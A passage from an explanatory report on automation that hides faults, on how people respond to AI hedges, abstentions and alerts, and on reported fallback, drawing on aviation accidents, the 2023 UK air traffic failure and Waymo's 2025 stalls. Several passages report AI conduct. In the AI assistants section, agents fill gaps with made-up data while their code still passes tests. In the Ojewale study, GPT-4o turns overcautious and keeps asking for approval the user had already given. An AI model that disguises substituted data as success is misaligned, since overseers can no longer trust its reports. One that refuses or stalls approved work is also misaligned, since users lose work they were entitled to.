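The autopilot made no difference to how quickly pilots noticed the engine failure. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 noticed it from a falling pressure gauge, and none mentioned the turning column as the first sign, though 13 had their hands on the column. Since the autopilot was flying, they may have had more attention for the gauges.

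No gauge showed the ice, and eight pilots flying on autopilot noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. The difference in average detection times just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.058). The two pilots who noticed late while flying by hand had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it, so people can also mask a fault from themselves.

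The 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column while the autopilot flew through the icing noticed the problem 23 seconds earlier on average than the other seven. Two of the 13 noticed it only after the stall began, compared with six of the other seven. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may have chosen to hold the column. The result still supports Norman's point that a visible wheel is not enough, and it raises a concern about newer aircraft whose controls do not move with the autopilot.

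The pilots' reaction times in the experiment may differ from those on a routine flight. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, which would make them quicker, but the unfamiliar cockpit could have slowed them. Van den Eijkel and colleagues also note that a jet airliner would have given warnings in situations like these. Most importantly for Norman's argument, they compared an autopilot with a pilot flying by hand. To test the effect of silence, they would have needed another group with the same autopilot and a message that its correction was growing.

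Regulators have issued guidance without waiting for that test. In *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, the thesis behind the experiment, van den Eijkel (2023) quotes FAA guidance that designers of large aircraft should address the possibility that the autopilot could mask a condition from the crew. For smaller aircraft, the FAA advises pilots to consider not using the autopilot when they can see ice. Van den Eijkel points out that neither document gives pilots examples of masking or a way to check for it.

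### AI assistants

People who supervise AI assistants seem to use similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work. But an agent that fills a gap with made-up data can still write fluently, and its code may still pass the tests, so these checks would miss the substitution.

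AI help does not always make people worse at catching errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that people answered in place of an AI model that had low confidence on them. Help based on the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and there was no sign that the help misled people. However, these people were answering the questions themselves rather than monitoring a system that was usually right, so they had little chance to become complacent.

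*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied users who had to supervise AI agents. The agents sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a defect that nothing on the screen revealed. Users caught the silent defects more often immediately after a visible failure. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", so they checked more carefully in the next round. The advantage shrank if a correct result came between the failure and the defect.

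Silent compensation makes otherwise visible failures look like successes, so it would remove the events that prompted these users to check. The experiment supports this inference but did not test it, because the agents' failures were visible or hidden by design, with no fallback covering for them. The effect also faded quickly, so an occasional visible failure would probably not keep users alert for long.

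## How operators respond to flags and abstentions

A flag helps only if it leads the user to a better decision. A system can show a confidence level for each case, hedge its answers in words, or withhold an answer and leave the decision to the user. Researchers have tested all three on people, and the results depend heavily on exactly what the user sees.

Many evaluations of abstention, including Konuk and colleagues' ultrasound study, assume without testing that people who know an AI has declined a case will judge it just as well as people working without AI.

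### Confidence that changes from case to case

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of a system's changing confidence on 30 flight instructors. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change as they flew.

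The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. This matters because ice on the tail can call for almost the opposite response to ice on the wings.

An overall reliability figure is an average, so a pilot cannot use it to decide which advice to doubt. A display that updates the system's confidence can show when to look for other evidence. But the pilots had 28 approaches in which to learn what a given level of confidence meant, and someone who consults an AI adviser once a month gets much less practice.

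### Hedged answers

A language model can express doubt in its answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. Everyone could use other sources. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
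|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with hedges such as "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly improved people's accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. About 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

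The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, but accuracy still rose. In the first-person group, people answered 75.7% of questions correctly when the AI hedged and 73.6% when it didn't, which was not a significant difference. The hedges may therefore have made people more careful in general. They also had some effect on individual questions, since people trusted hedged answers less and were more likely to search the internet after seeing one.

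Hedging a correct answer can lower accuracy. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. By these figures, a hedge improves accuracy on average only if the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. This estimate is rough because it comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that an AI that is right 95% of the time would lower accuracy by hedging at random and would have to concentrate its hedges on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

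First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system again, to 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the unhedged version. That reluctance is sensible when a search engine is wrong half the time, but it would be a drawback for an accurate one. Most participants who saw hedges thought the AI had been unable to answer the question properly. A few suspected it of protecting its reputation or avoiding liability.

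The choice of words matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

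Nearly all the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably received about 25 responses. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still gave the same answer as the AI 73.4% of the time when it hedged in the first person. This is consistent with the 4%, because someone can doubt an answer, check it and still agree. Both results are early, and people who now use AI every day may read these phrases differently.

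### Withheld answers

Conservation researchers use cameras that take a picture when something moves, and about seven in ten of the pictures contain no animal. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used an AI system that sorts these pictures and refers about 1% of them to a person. They asked 198 volunteers to decide whether each of 80 referred pictures contained an animal. The message shown with a picture varied, and each volunteer saw 20 pictures with each version. The table gives the share of pictures that volunteers judged correctly.

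| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice that the AI had deferred | 58.4% | About 57% |
| Notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from averages in the paper. Volunteers did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not know its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think people took the notice as a sign that a picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not test this.

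The AI was right on half of the pictures in the experiment. Showing its prediction without a notice raised the volunteers' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. The pictures that the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too, so volunteers were often unsure about them and easy to sway.

If these two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only if the AI were right on more than about 63% of the pictures it referred. In the full collection, it was right on 57.7% of the pictures it referred. A system that abstains well has this problem by design, because it withholds the predictions that are most likely to be wrong.

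Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would hold for other tasks, and a later experiment with clinicians supports their caution. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each has its own treatment.

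Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. The AI scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. It showed 125 clinicians every score. For the other 134, it withheld all its wrong predictions and a few right ones, replacing them with a message that the model "defers to you". It still showed the same patient's other scores. The results below cover only the causes for which the AI had a prediction to withhold.

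| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given to patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may take the missing score to mean that pneumonia is unlikely. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld score did not mean a condition was unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have read it that way anyway, or that the causes with scores came to mind more easily. They add that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

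In the wildlife experiment, the AI made only one prediction per picture, so a volunteer could not compare a missing prediction with others for the same picture. The ward's risk score is more like the clinicians' task. If its software showed points for five organ systems and left the liver blank, a nurse might read the blank as a zero, the error that abstaining should prevent.

The clinicians' study tested abstention under favourable conditions. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, but a real system would miss some. However, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42%. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because both saw their cases in the same order. The clinicians were also answering a survey, not treating patients.

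Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Withholding predictions raised the rate of missed treatment by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their work, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Jabbour and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Li and Steyvers as evidence that people can learn from experience how far to trust an AI.

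These experiments show that telling reviewers the system has abstained can raise or lower their error rate. Designers who use that rate to set the threshold for abstaining should therefore measure it on reviewers who have been told.

### The effect on later advice

A system's abstentions may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest retirement savings. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they had been right.

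One group received advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI withheld advice on two random decisions from the third to the sixth and displayed "No advice available". On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a good option they had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched. The researchers classed 115 participants as experts because those participants rated their own financial skills highly.

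| | Advice on every decision | Advice sometimes withheld | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 |

In the main test, abstention affected the two groups differently (*p* = 0.016 after adjusting for factors such as initial confidence and response time, and *p* = 0.027 without the adjustment). The fall among non-experts was not significant on its own, so the study is only weak evidence that abstention puts ordinary users off.

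The result also depends on the cut-off for self-rated skill used to define experts. The difference between the groups was smaller and not significant at two lower cut-offs, and larger at higher ones, though the highest left only 30 people in the expert group. People's accuracy on the questions did not predict how they reacted to abstention, so their belief in their own skill seems to matter more than their actual skill.

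Abstention may have done more to prevent a decline in the experts' acceptance of advice than to increase it. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, the rate went from 60.6% to 67.2%. The later gap between the two groups was significant (*p* = 0.013), but the decline among those who always received advice was not (*p* = 0.082).

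Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the burden of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgment. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained reported less of this burden (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). But this reduction explained only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

Another explanation is that constant advice annoyed the experts. On two of the middle decisions, the AI that always gave advice recommended a different good option even to people who had already chosen well. Participants in that group received advice that differed from their own choice about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once in the other group. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreements accepted less advice later, but only 55 experts always received advice, too few to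 rule this explanation out.

The AI's advice was always sound, so abstaining could only deprive people of good advice. The AI abstained at random, although participants had read that it would give advice only when this was highly valuable. The experiment therefore measures how people react to a selective adviser, not the benefit of withholding wrong advice. During the four decisions in which the AI sometimes abstained, people's final answers were right 83% of the time, compared with 91% for those who always received advice.

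The experts made up for this on the last two decisions, when those whose AI had sometimes abstained were right 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the other experts. Over the last six decisions, abstention made little difference to the number the experts got right, but it reduced everyone else's by nearly half a decision per person. A real system would mostly withhold advice that was likely to be wrong, so abstention should do less harm and might help.

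### False alarms and alert fatigue

Operators also have limited attention for flags, and false alarms can quickly exhaust it when faults are rare. Suppose the ward receives 200 laboratory results a day and one in 1,000 is corrupted. The software flags every corrupted result but also 2% of the good ones. In five days the nurses see one genuine flag and about 20 false ones. A nurse who ignores every flag will be right about 95% of them but will miss every corrupted result.

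A 2% false-alarm rate is 20 times the rate of real faults. Reducing it to 0.1% would give the nurses one false flag for each genuine one, and they would have good reason to check every flag.

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were probably correct, since clinicians can safely ignore an alert about a harmless drug combination. But a clinician who has dismissed many such alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

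Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. If that reduction compounds, clinicians are only about a third as likely to accept a reminder that arrives with three others as one that arrives alone. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. But the researchers found no evidence that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert, which suggests that volume and repetition reduced acceptance more than time did. The study observed ordinary practice, so patients who set off many reminders may differ from those who set off one.

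### An abrupt handover on Air France 447

An accurate flag can also come too suddenly and explain too little. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the computers rejected the airspeed readings because they disagreed. The autopilot disconnected with an alarm, automatic control of engine power stopped, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

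The automation had promptly detected the fault and did not act on the bad data, unlike the sensor unit on Malaysia Airlines 124. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

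When airspeed readings are unreliable, the procedure is to hold a known nose angle and engine power. The crew did not do this. They knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but they received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The BEA listed the missing message among the factors that contributed to the accident. The two co-pilots, who were alone in the cockpit when the accident began, also had to fly by hand at high altitude. They had not been trained to do this, and had little chance to practise because the automation was dependable.

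The handover did not make a crash inevitable. The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings at cruising altitude, and all ended safely.

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers treated the readings behind the warning as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. The system gave no notice that it was abstaining, so the pilots could not tell its silence from the silence of a normal flight.

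## When to stop and how to carry on visibly

On Air France 447, the automation stopped promptly and for a good reason, and the pilots who took over lost control of the aircraft. The case against stopping is even stronger when the problem is minor. A European rocket, the UK's flight-planning system and a fleet of driverless taxis all stopped over problems much smaller than the harm that followed.

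### Ariane 501

The Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996 and began to break up after about 39 seconds. It had two guidance units that measured its movement and orientation, one active and one on standby. Both ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the other.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the rocket's loss to a routine that aligned the guidance units before launch. The routine had no purpose after lift-off, but engineers had kept a setting from the earlier Ariane 4 that left it running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and one of the routine's numbers exceeded 32,767, the largest value its storage format could hold. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They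 left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed those values could not get too large.

The specification required a unit that had this type of software error to report the failure, save the details and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second. The main computer then treated some of the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself.

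The number that caused the shutdown was irrelevant to the flight, and both guidance units were otherwise working. The Board wrote that it was "the decision to cease the processor operation which finally proved fatal". The units could not restart in flight because it is too difficult to recalculate a rocket's angle after a shutdown. The designers had planned for random hardware failures, but not for a software error that both units shared.

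The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. Its recommendations, listed in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, include never allowing a sensor to stop sending "best-effort data" and, where possible, confining an error to the task in which it occurs. If the error had stopped only the alignment routine, the rocket would have kept its guidance.

The evidence for the cause is strong, since investigators reproduced the error in simulations and found its details in the memory of the recovered units. But the advice to keep sending data needs a qualification, because the sensor unit on Malaysia Airlines 124 also kept sending data, marked as valid, and the autopilot followed it into a near-stall. A best estimate is much safer if the receiving equipment can distinguish it from a normal reading.

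### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

NATS, the company that manages most of the UK's air traffic, uses software to convert airlines' flight plans into a form its controllers can use. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software then searched for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

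The software rejected two possible exit points because they were missing from the airline's original plan. It accepted the next one, Deauville in France, because its code, DVL, appeared in that plan. But DVL there meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it.

The software stopped to avoid sending false data to controllers. A backup running the same software took over, received the same plan and stopped too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter plans by hand, which reduced capacity from about 800 plans an hour to about 60.

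Controllers still had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as flights changed. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00, and removed the last restrictions at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure.

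The engineers had trouble restarting the software because the system that fed it kept sending the same plan. According to the NATS investigation report, the log recorded when the software had stopped but did not identify the plan. The engineers contacted the manufacturer at 12:39, and by 12:58 it had told them how to isolate the plan, although nobody yet knew what was wrong with it.

The independent panel asked why the software had not set aside the one plan and processed the rest. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether the problem was limited to one plan, and that the error had interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The manufacturer added that the system must not lose plans, because later messages update earlier ones. The panel still concluded that the system should have had a better way to deal with such data, for example by quarantining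 it. In its preliminary report, quoted by Computer Weekly, NATS had also acknowledged that removing the message would have been "a better way to handle this specific logic error".

The panel's position is more convincing. The software normally processes plans four hours before controllers need them, and staff who can enter 60 plans an hour could easily have entered one. The software could have set aside the first bad plan, alerted an engineer and stopped only if several more failed, which would have addressed NATS's concern about a wider problem. Setting the plan aside would also have kept a false route away from controllers, as stopping did.

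The panel accepted that full manual cover was not justified. NATS estimated that handling 80% of the software's workload by hand would take about 200 extra people and cost £10.75 million a year. Over the five years the software had been in use, that comes to about £54 million, which is less than this one failure cost. But NATS also expected so much manual entry to introduce errors.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

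On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and taxis waited in streets that were already congested.

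According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled, and people had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. At least three hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo described these obstructions to the state regulator as a "small number of instances".

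KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that a stall meant a stop of two minutes or more, so the total of 1,500 may include many short ones. It also reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. In March 2026 the company had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If 1,500 cars had asked for help at once, each worker would have had about 21 requests. Waymo said it could add workers when demand rose.

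Waymo told the city that its cars handled the early part of the power cut well, but that requests built up as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Each car was following a reasonable rule, but the company had too few people available when hundreds of cars followed it at once. Stanford CIS points out that some taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

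Waymo has since changed its software so that it can alert its cars to a regional power cut. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a company director explains that the cars then do not need to request help at dark traffic lights. This should prevent a similar backlog, but it also removes a human check. The 7,000 successful crossings are limited evidence that the cars can do without that check. They include crossings by cars that had high confidence from the start and by cars that had received confirmation, so they do not show how well a car with low confidence would cross without help.

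### When stopping is safe

The designers in each case assumed that someone or something else would take over:

| Case | Situation after stopping | Who or what was meant to take over | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | A rocket in flight without guidance | An identical guidance unit | It had just stopped because of the same error |
| UK air traffic | Aircraft on the ground could wait, but those in the air could not | Staff entering plans by hand | They could handle less than a tenth of the usual number |
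| Waymo | Cars stood still, some in junctions or traffic lanes | Remote workers | Too many cars asked for help at once |

Stopping is safe only if the system has a safe state, in which it can stop without causing harm, and someone can take over while that state is still safe. The rocket had no safe state after lift-off. A taxi can safely wait at a junction for ten seconds, but not for 40 minutes in front of an ambulance. Stored flight data gave NATS more time, but that time ran out before the engineers had fixed the software.

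Designers also have to consider how many cases could need help at once. Chow's rule, as explained earlier, assigns a fixed penalty to each review, which is reasonable if uncertain cases arrive one at a time. But a power cut or a broken link can make hundreds of cases uncertain together. If 800 plans arrive each hour and staff can enter only 60, the backlog grows by 740 an hour. Each further abstention then carries a larger penalty than the last because the case joins a longer queue.

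Staffing for an average day is therefore not enough. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and normally refers 2% of them, so its reviewers see 20. If a shared fault makes every case uncertain, they will receive 1,000. A designer who cannot provide enough reviewers for that load needs a way for the system to carry on with at least some of the cases.

The harm also depends on how much of the system stops. Ariane's guidance units could have stopped one routine, and NATS's software could have set aside one plan. A Waymo car could have pulled over before asking for help, as the company told its fleet to do after suspending the service. In all three cases, a narrower stop would probably have avoided most of the harm without ignoring the original problem.

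### The parts of reported fallback

When there is no safe state or no one to take over, the system has to carry on. In reported fallback, it uses a substitute and tells both the user and the maintainer. The accidents and outages provide evidence for separate parts of this approach, mainly by showing what happened when one was missing.

#### A status for each value

Each value should have a label showing where it came from. The ward's software could label a bilirubin result as measured, carried forward from an earlier day, assumed or missing. Anything calculated from that value should show the label too. If the screen showed a score as "8, liver assumed, true total 8 to 12", the nurse would know to get the missing result.

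The label is useful only if the next program reads it. Ariane's guidance units had to report their failure on the data link, but the main computer used diagnostic output as flight data. The Royal Majesty's receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the manufacturer of the autopilot had not programmed the autopilot to read that code. Programs are safer if they treat any value with a missing or unfamiliar label as doubtful. Engineers can test this by sending a value marked as invalid and checking what the program does with it.

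AI systems can attach a similar record to each decision. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a small model that answers yes, no or "to be decided". The system stores each answer with the model's version, its probabilities and the threshold in force, which makes the decision easier to investigate later. The answer can still be wrong. On 44,597 test cases, the model chose the right answer 82.6% of the time, and it was weakest on the cases it should have deferred.

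#### A display of the capacity in use

When a system corrects for a problem, users should see how much of its correcting capacity is in use. In the leaking hot-water valve example, this display would read 66% when the room was only 0.04 degrees too warm, leaving plenty of time to find the leak before the room heated up.

The display should also show what the system is correcting for. On Sriwijaya Air 182, a message reading "Holding against a roll to the left, 80% of limit" would have been harder to misunderstand than the position of the control wheel.

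The same idea applies when the spare capacity is people. Waymo could track the share of its remote workers who are busy and act before the figure reaches 100%, for example by having unsure cars pull over before they ask for help. Once cars are waiting in junctions, the display comes too late to help much.

#### A time limit

Many fallbacks become less accurate over time, so they need a time limit, which should depend on how quickly their error grows. The Royal Majesty drifted off its calculated track by about half a nautical mile an hour. If the officers could accept an error of two nautical miles, they could have relied on dead reckoning for about four hours, but they relied on it for more than 33.

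NATS had four hours of stored data, but according to the Civil Aviation Authority's review, the company believed it would have to restrict flights after about two hours however much data it stored, because by then there would be too many changes for staff to enter by hand. A substitute can therefore stop being useful well before it runs out.

Designers must also decide what happens at the limit. A sudden stop can cause the harm that the fallback was meant to prevent. NATS reduced traffic in steps, which gave staff time to adjust. The ward's software could accept yesterday's bilirubin result with a label, prompt the nurse to phone the laboratory when the result is a day old, and withhold the total only after two days. A rocket in flight has nothing better to switch to, so its guidance units should keep sending labelled estimates until the flight ends.

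#### A count and a repair deadline

Counting how often the fallback runs helps the maintainer distinguish an occasional lost result from a broken link. Each part should have its own count, because a single shared entry, like the one on Malaysia Airlines 124, cannot show that a unit is losing its spare parts. With a count, users also don't need an alarm for every substitution, which matters because frequent alarms soon lose their effect.

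The first use of the fallback should trigger a repair deadline. For the ward's two laboratory links, the deadline depends on the failure rate. Each link fails about once in 10,000 hours, so after one fails, the chance that the other fails within 72 hours is about 0.7%. Over four years, which is how long the 777 flew with its first broken accelerometer, that chance would be about 97%. To keep the risk below 1%, the hospital would have to repair the first link within about 100 hours.

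Anyone setting a deadline should also decide what happens when it passes. On the day of the UK failure, engineers followed the escalation procedure but did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours. NATS has since recommended that its procedure state when to ask a supplier for help. Using the backup regularly, as Amazon does, is a further check, because a failed backup then shows up in daily work.

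#### A stated reason for stopping

Even a system with a good fallback sometimes has to stop, and when it does, it should give a reason someone can act on. NATS's engineers knew within minutes that their software had stopped. If its log had shown that the plan from Los Angeles was the problem, they could have started looking hours earlier for a way to isolate it.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that take actions such as paying a bonus or restarting a server. It proposes that an agent pause before an action if it lacks required information, cannot confirm the current state of a system or does not have permission. The agent must then identify what is missing and ask a specific question, run one limited check or hand the task to a person with a full account of the problem. It also records the pause so that a maintainer can distinguish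 it from a crash.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "give Sarah a $500 bonus" in a company with two employees called Sarah. A separate program intercepts the payment and reports that the employee's number and the reason for the bonus are missing. The agent can then ask the user for both. Because the check runs outside the language model, the model cannot skip it.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this on seven models with 144 simulated tasks. The agent should have paused on 120 of them, while the other 24 had explicit approval. The table gives the range across the seven models:

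| Design | Unsafe tasks blocked | Approved tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions about pausing | 50.8% to 80.0% | 25.0% to 91.7% |
| Instructions to the model only | 63.3% to 83.3% | 4.2% to 83.3% |
| Separate checks before each action | 87.5% to 90.8% | 75.0% to 91.7% |

Instructions alone made some models far too cautious. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 approved tasks without instructions about pausing but only one with them, because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. With the separate checks, it completed 22. The model itself refused some of the unsafe tasks that the checks did not block, so those tasks did not necessarily lead to harm. But those refusals left no record, and the design was meant to provide one.

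The comparison is not entirely fair. The models with separate checks also received an instruction not to ask again once a user had approved an action, which could explain part of the improvement on approved tasks. The models without instructions about pausing were told to "proceed with requests efficiently", which may have made them more reckless than usual. The tasks covered only two kinds of work, human resources and server management, and several of the models are now old.

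Evidence from a working product comes from EARS, a method that trained the smaller models in a shop-management assistant to give a reason when they stop. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50, but the assistant had no filters for gender or age. Before the training, the smaller model searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant told the merchant it had found none. After the training, the assistant explained that these filters were unavailable and suggested others.

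The training raised the share of correct responses by more than 10 percentage points, while describing the possible reasons in the models' instructions, without the training, raised it by only 2. Nearly all the improvement was in requests to select groups of customers. Responses to questions about sales figures hardly changed, probably because fewer than 2% of those questions called for abstention, compared with about 24% of the customer-group requests.

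Experts also judged the assistant's handling of 2,000 real queries, rating 84% as successful with EARS and 71.5% with the existing system. When a smaller model abstained, it was right to do so 93% of the time, but it abstained in only 70% of the cases where it should have and answered the other 30% without marking those answers as doubtful.

Neither study tested a system that stopped equally often without giving a reason. The results therefore show that better stopping helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the explanation. The delay at NATS is a reason to expect some benefit from explanations, at least for the people who make the repair.

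### Comparing the costs

The choice between the designs depends on the cost of manual work. Suppose a fault makes 50 cases a day uncertain. If a fallback gets ten of them wrong and each error costs $100, the errors cost $1,000 a day. If the system stops on these cases instead, people handle them at $5 each, or $250 a day.

Suppose that nobody notices a silent fallback for 60 days, while a reported fallback or a stop leads to a repair in two days. The last column shows what happens if manual handling costs $50 a case:

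| Design | Days until repair | Total cost, manual handling at $5 | Total cost, manual handling at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent fallback | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Reported fallback | 2 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Stopping | 2 | $500 | $5,000 |

Stopping costs the least when manual handling costs under $20 a case, and reported fallback costs the least when manual handling costs more than that. The $20 threshold again follows from Chow's rule, since the fallback is wrong in 20% of cases and each error costs $100. Silent fallback costs the most in both columns, entirely because the fault lasts 30 times as long.

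The example assumes that people repair a fault as quickly after a reported fallback as after a stop. But work continues during a fallback, so they may feel less pressure to fix the fault. At the higher price of manual work, reported fallback is cheaper than stopping only if the repair takes less than five days. If everyone ignores the reports for 60 days, reported fallback costs as much as silent fallback, so its advantage depends on an enforced repair deadline.

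It also assumes that the system can identify the 50 uncertain cases. If the system had to stop all 1,000 daily cases, handling them manually at $5 each would cost $10,000 over two days, five times as much as reported fallback. NATS had a similar problem when a single unreadable flight plan forced staff to enter all the others by hand.

Several other costs are missing:

- People make mistakes too. If they got five of the 50 cases wrong, stopping would cost another $1,000 over the two days. At the lower price of manual work, it would still be cheaper than reported fallback, at $1,500.
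- A user who sees that a value is assumed may catch some of the errors. If users caught half of them at no extra cost, reported fallback would cost $1,000 instead of $2,000.
- The staff may be unable to handle 50 extra cases a day, and the cases that wait may become more urgent.
- Detecting faults and investigating false alarms costs money even on days when nothing is wrong.
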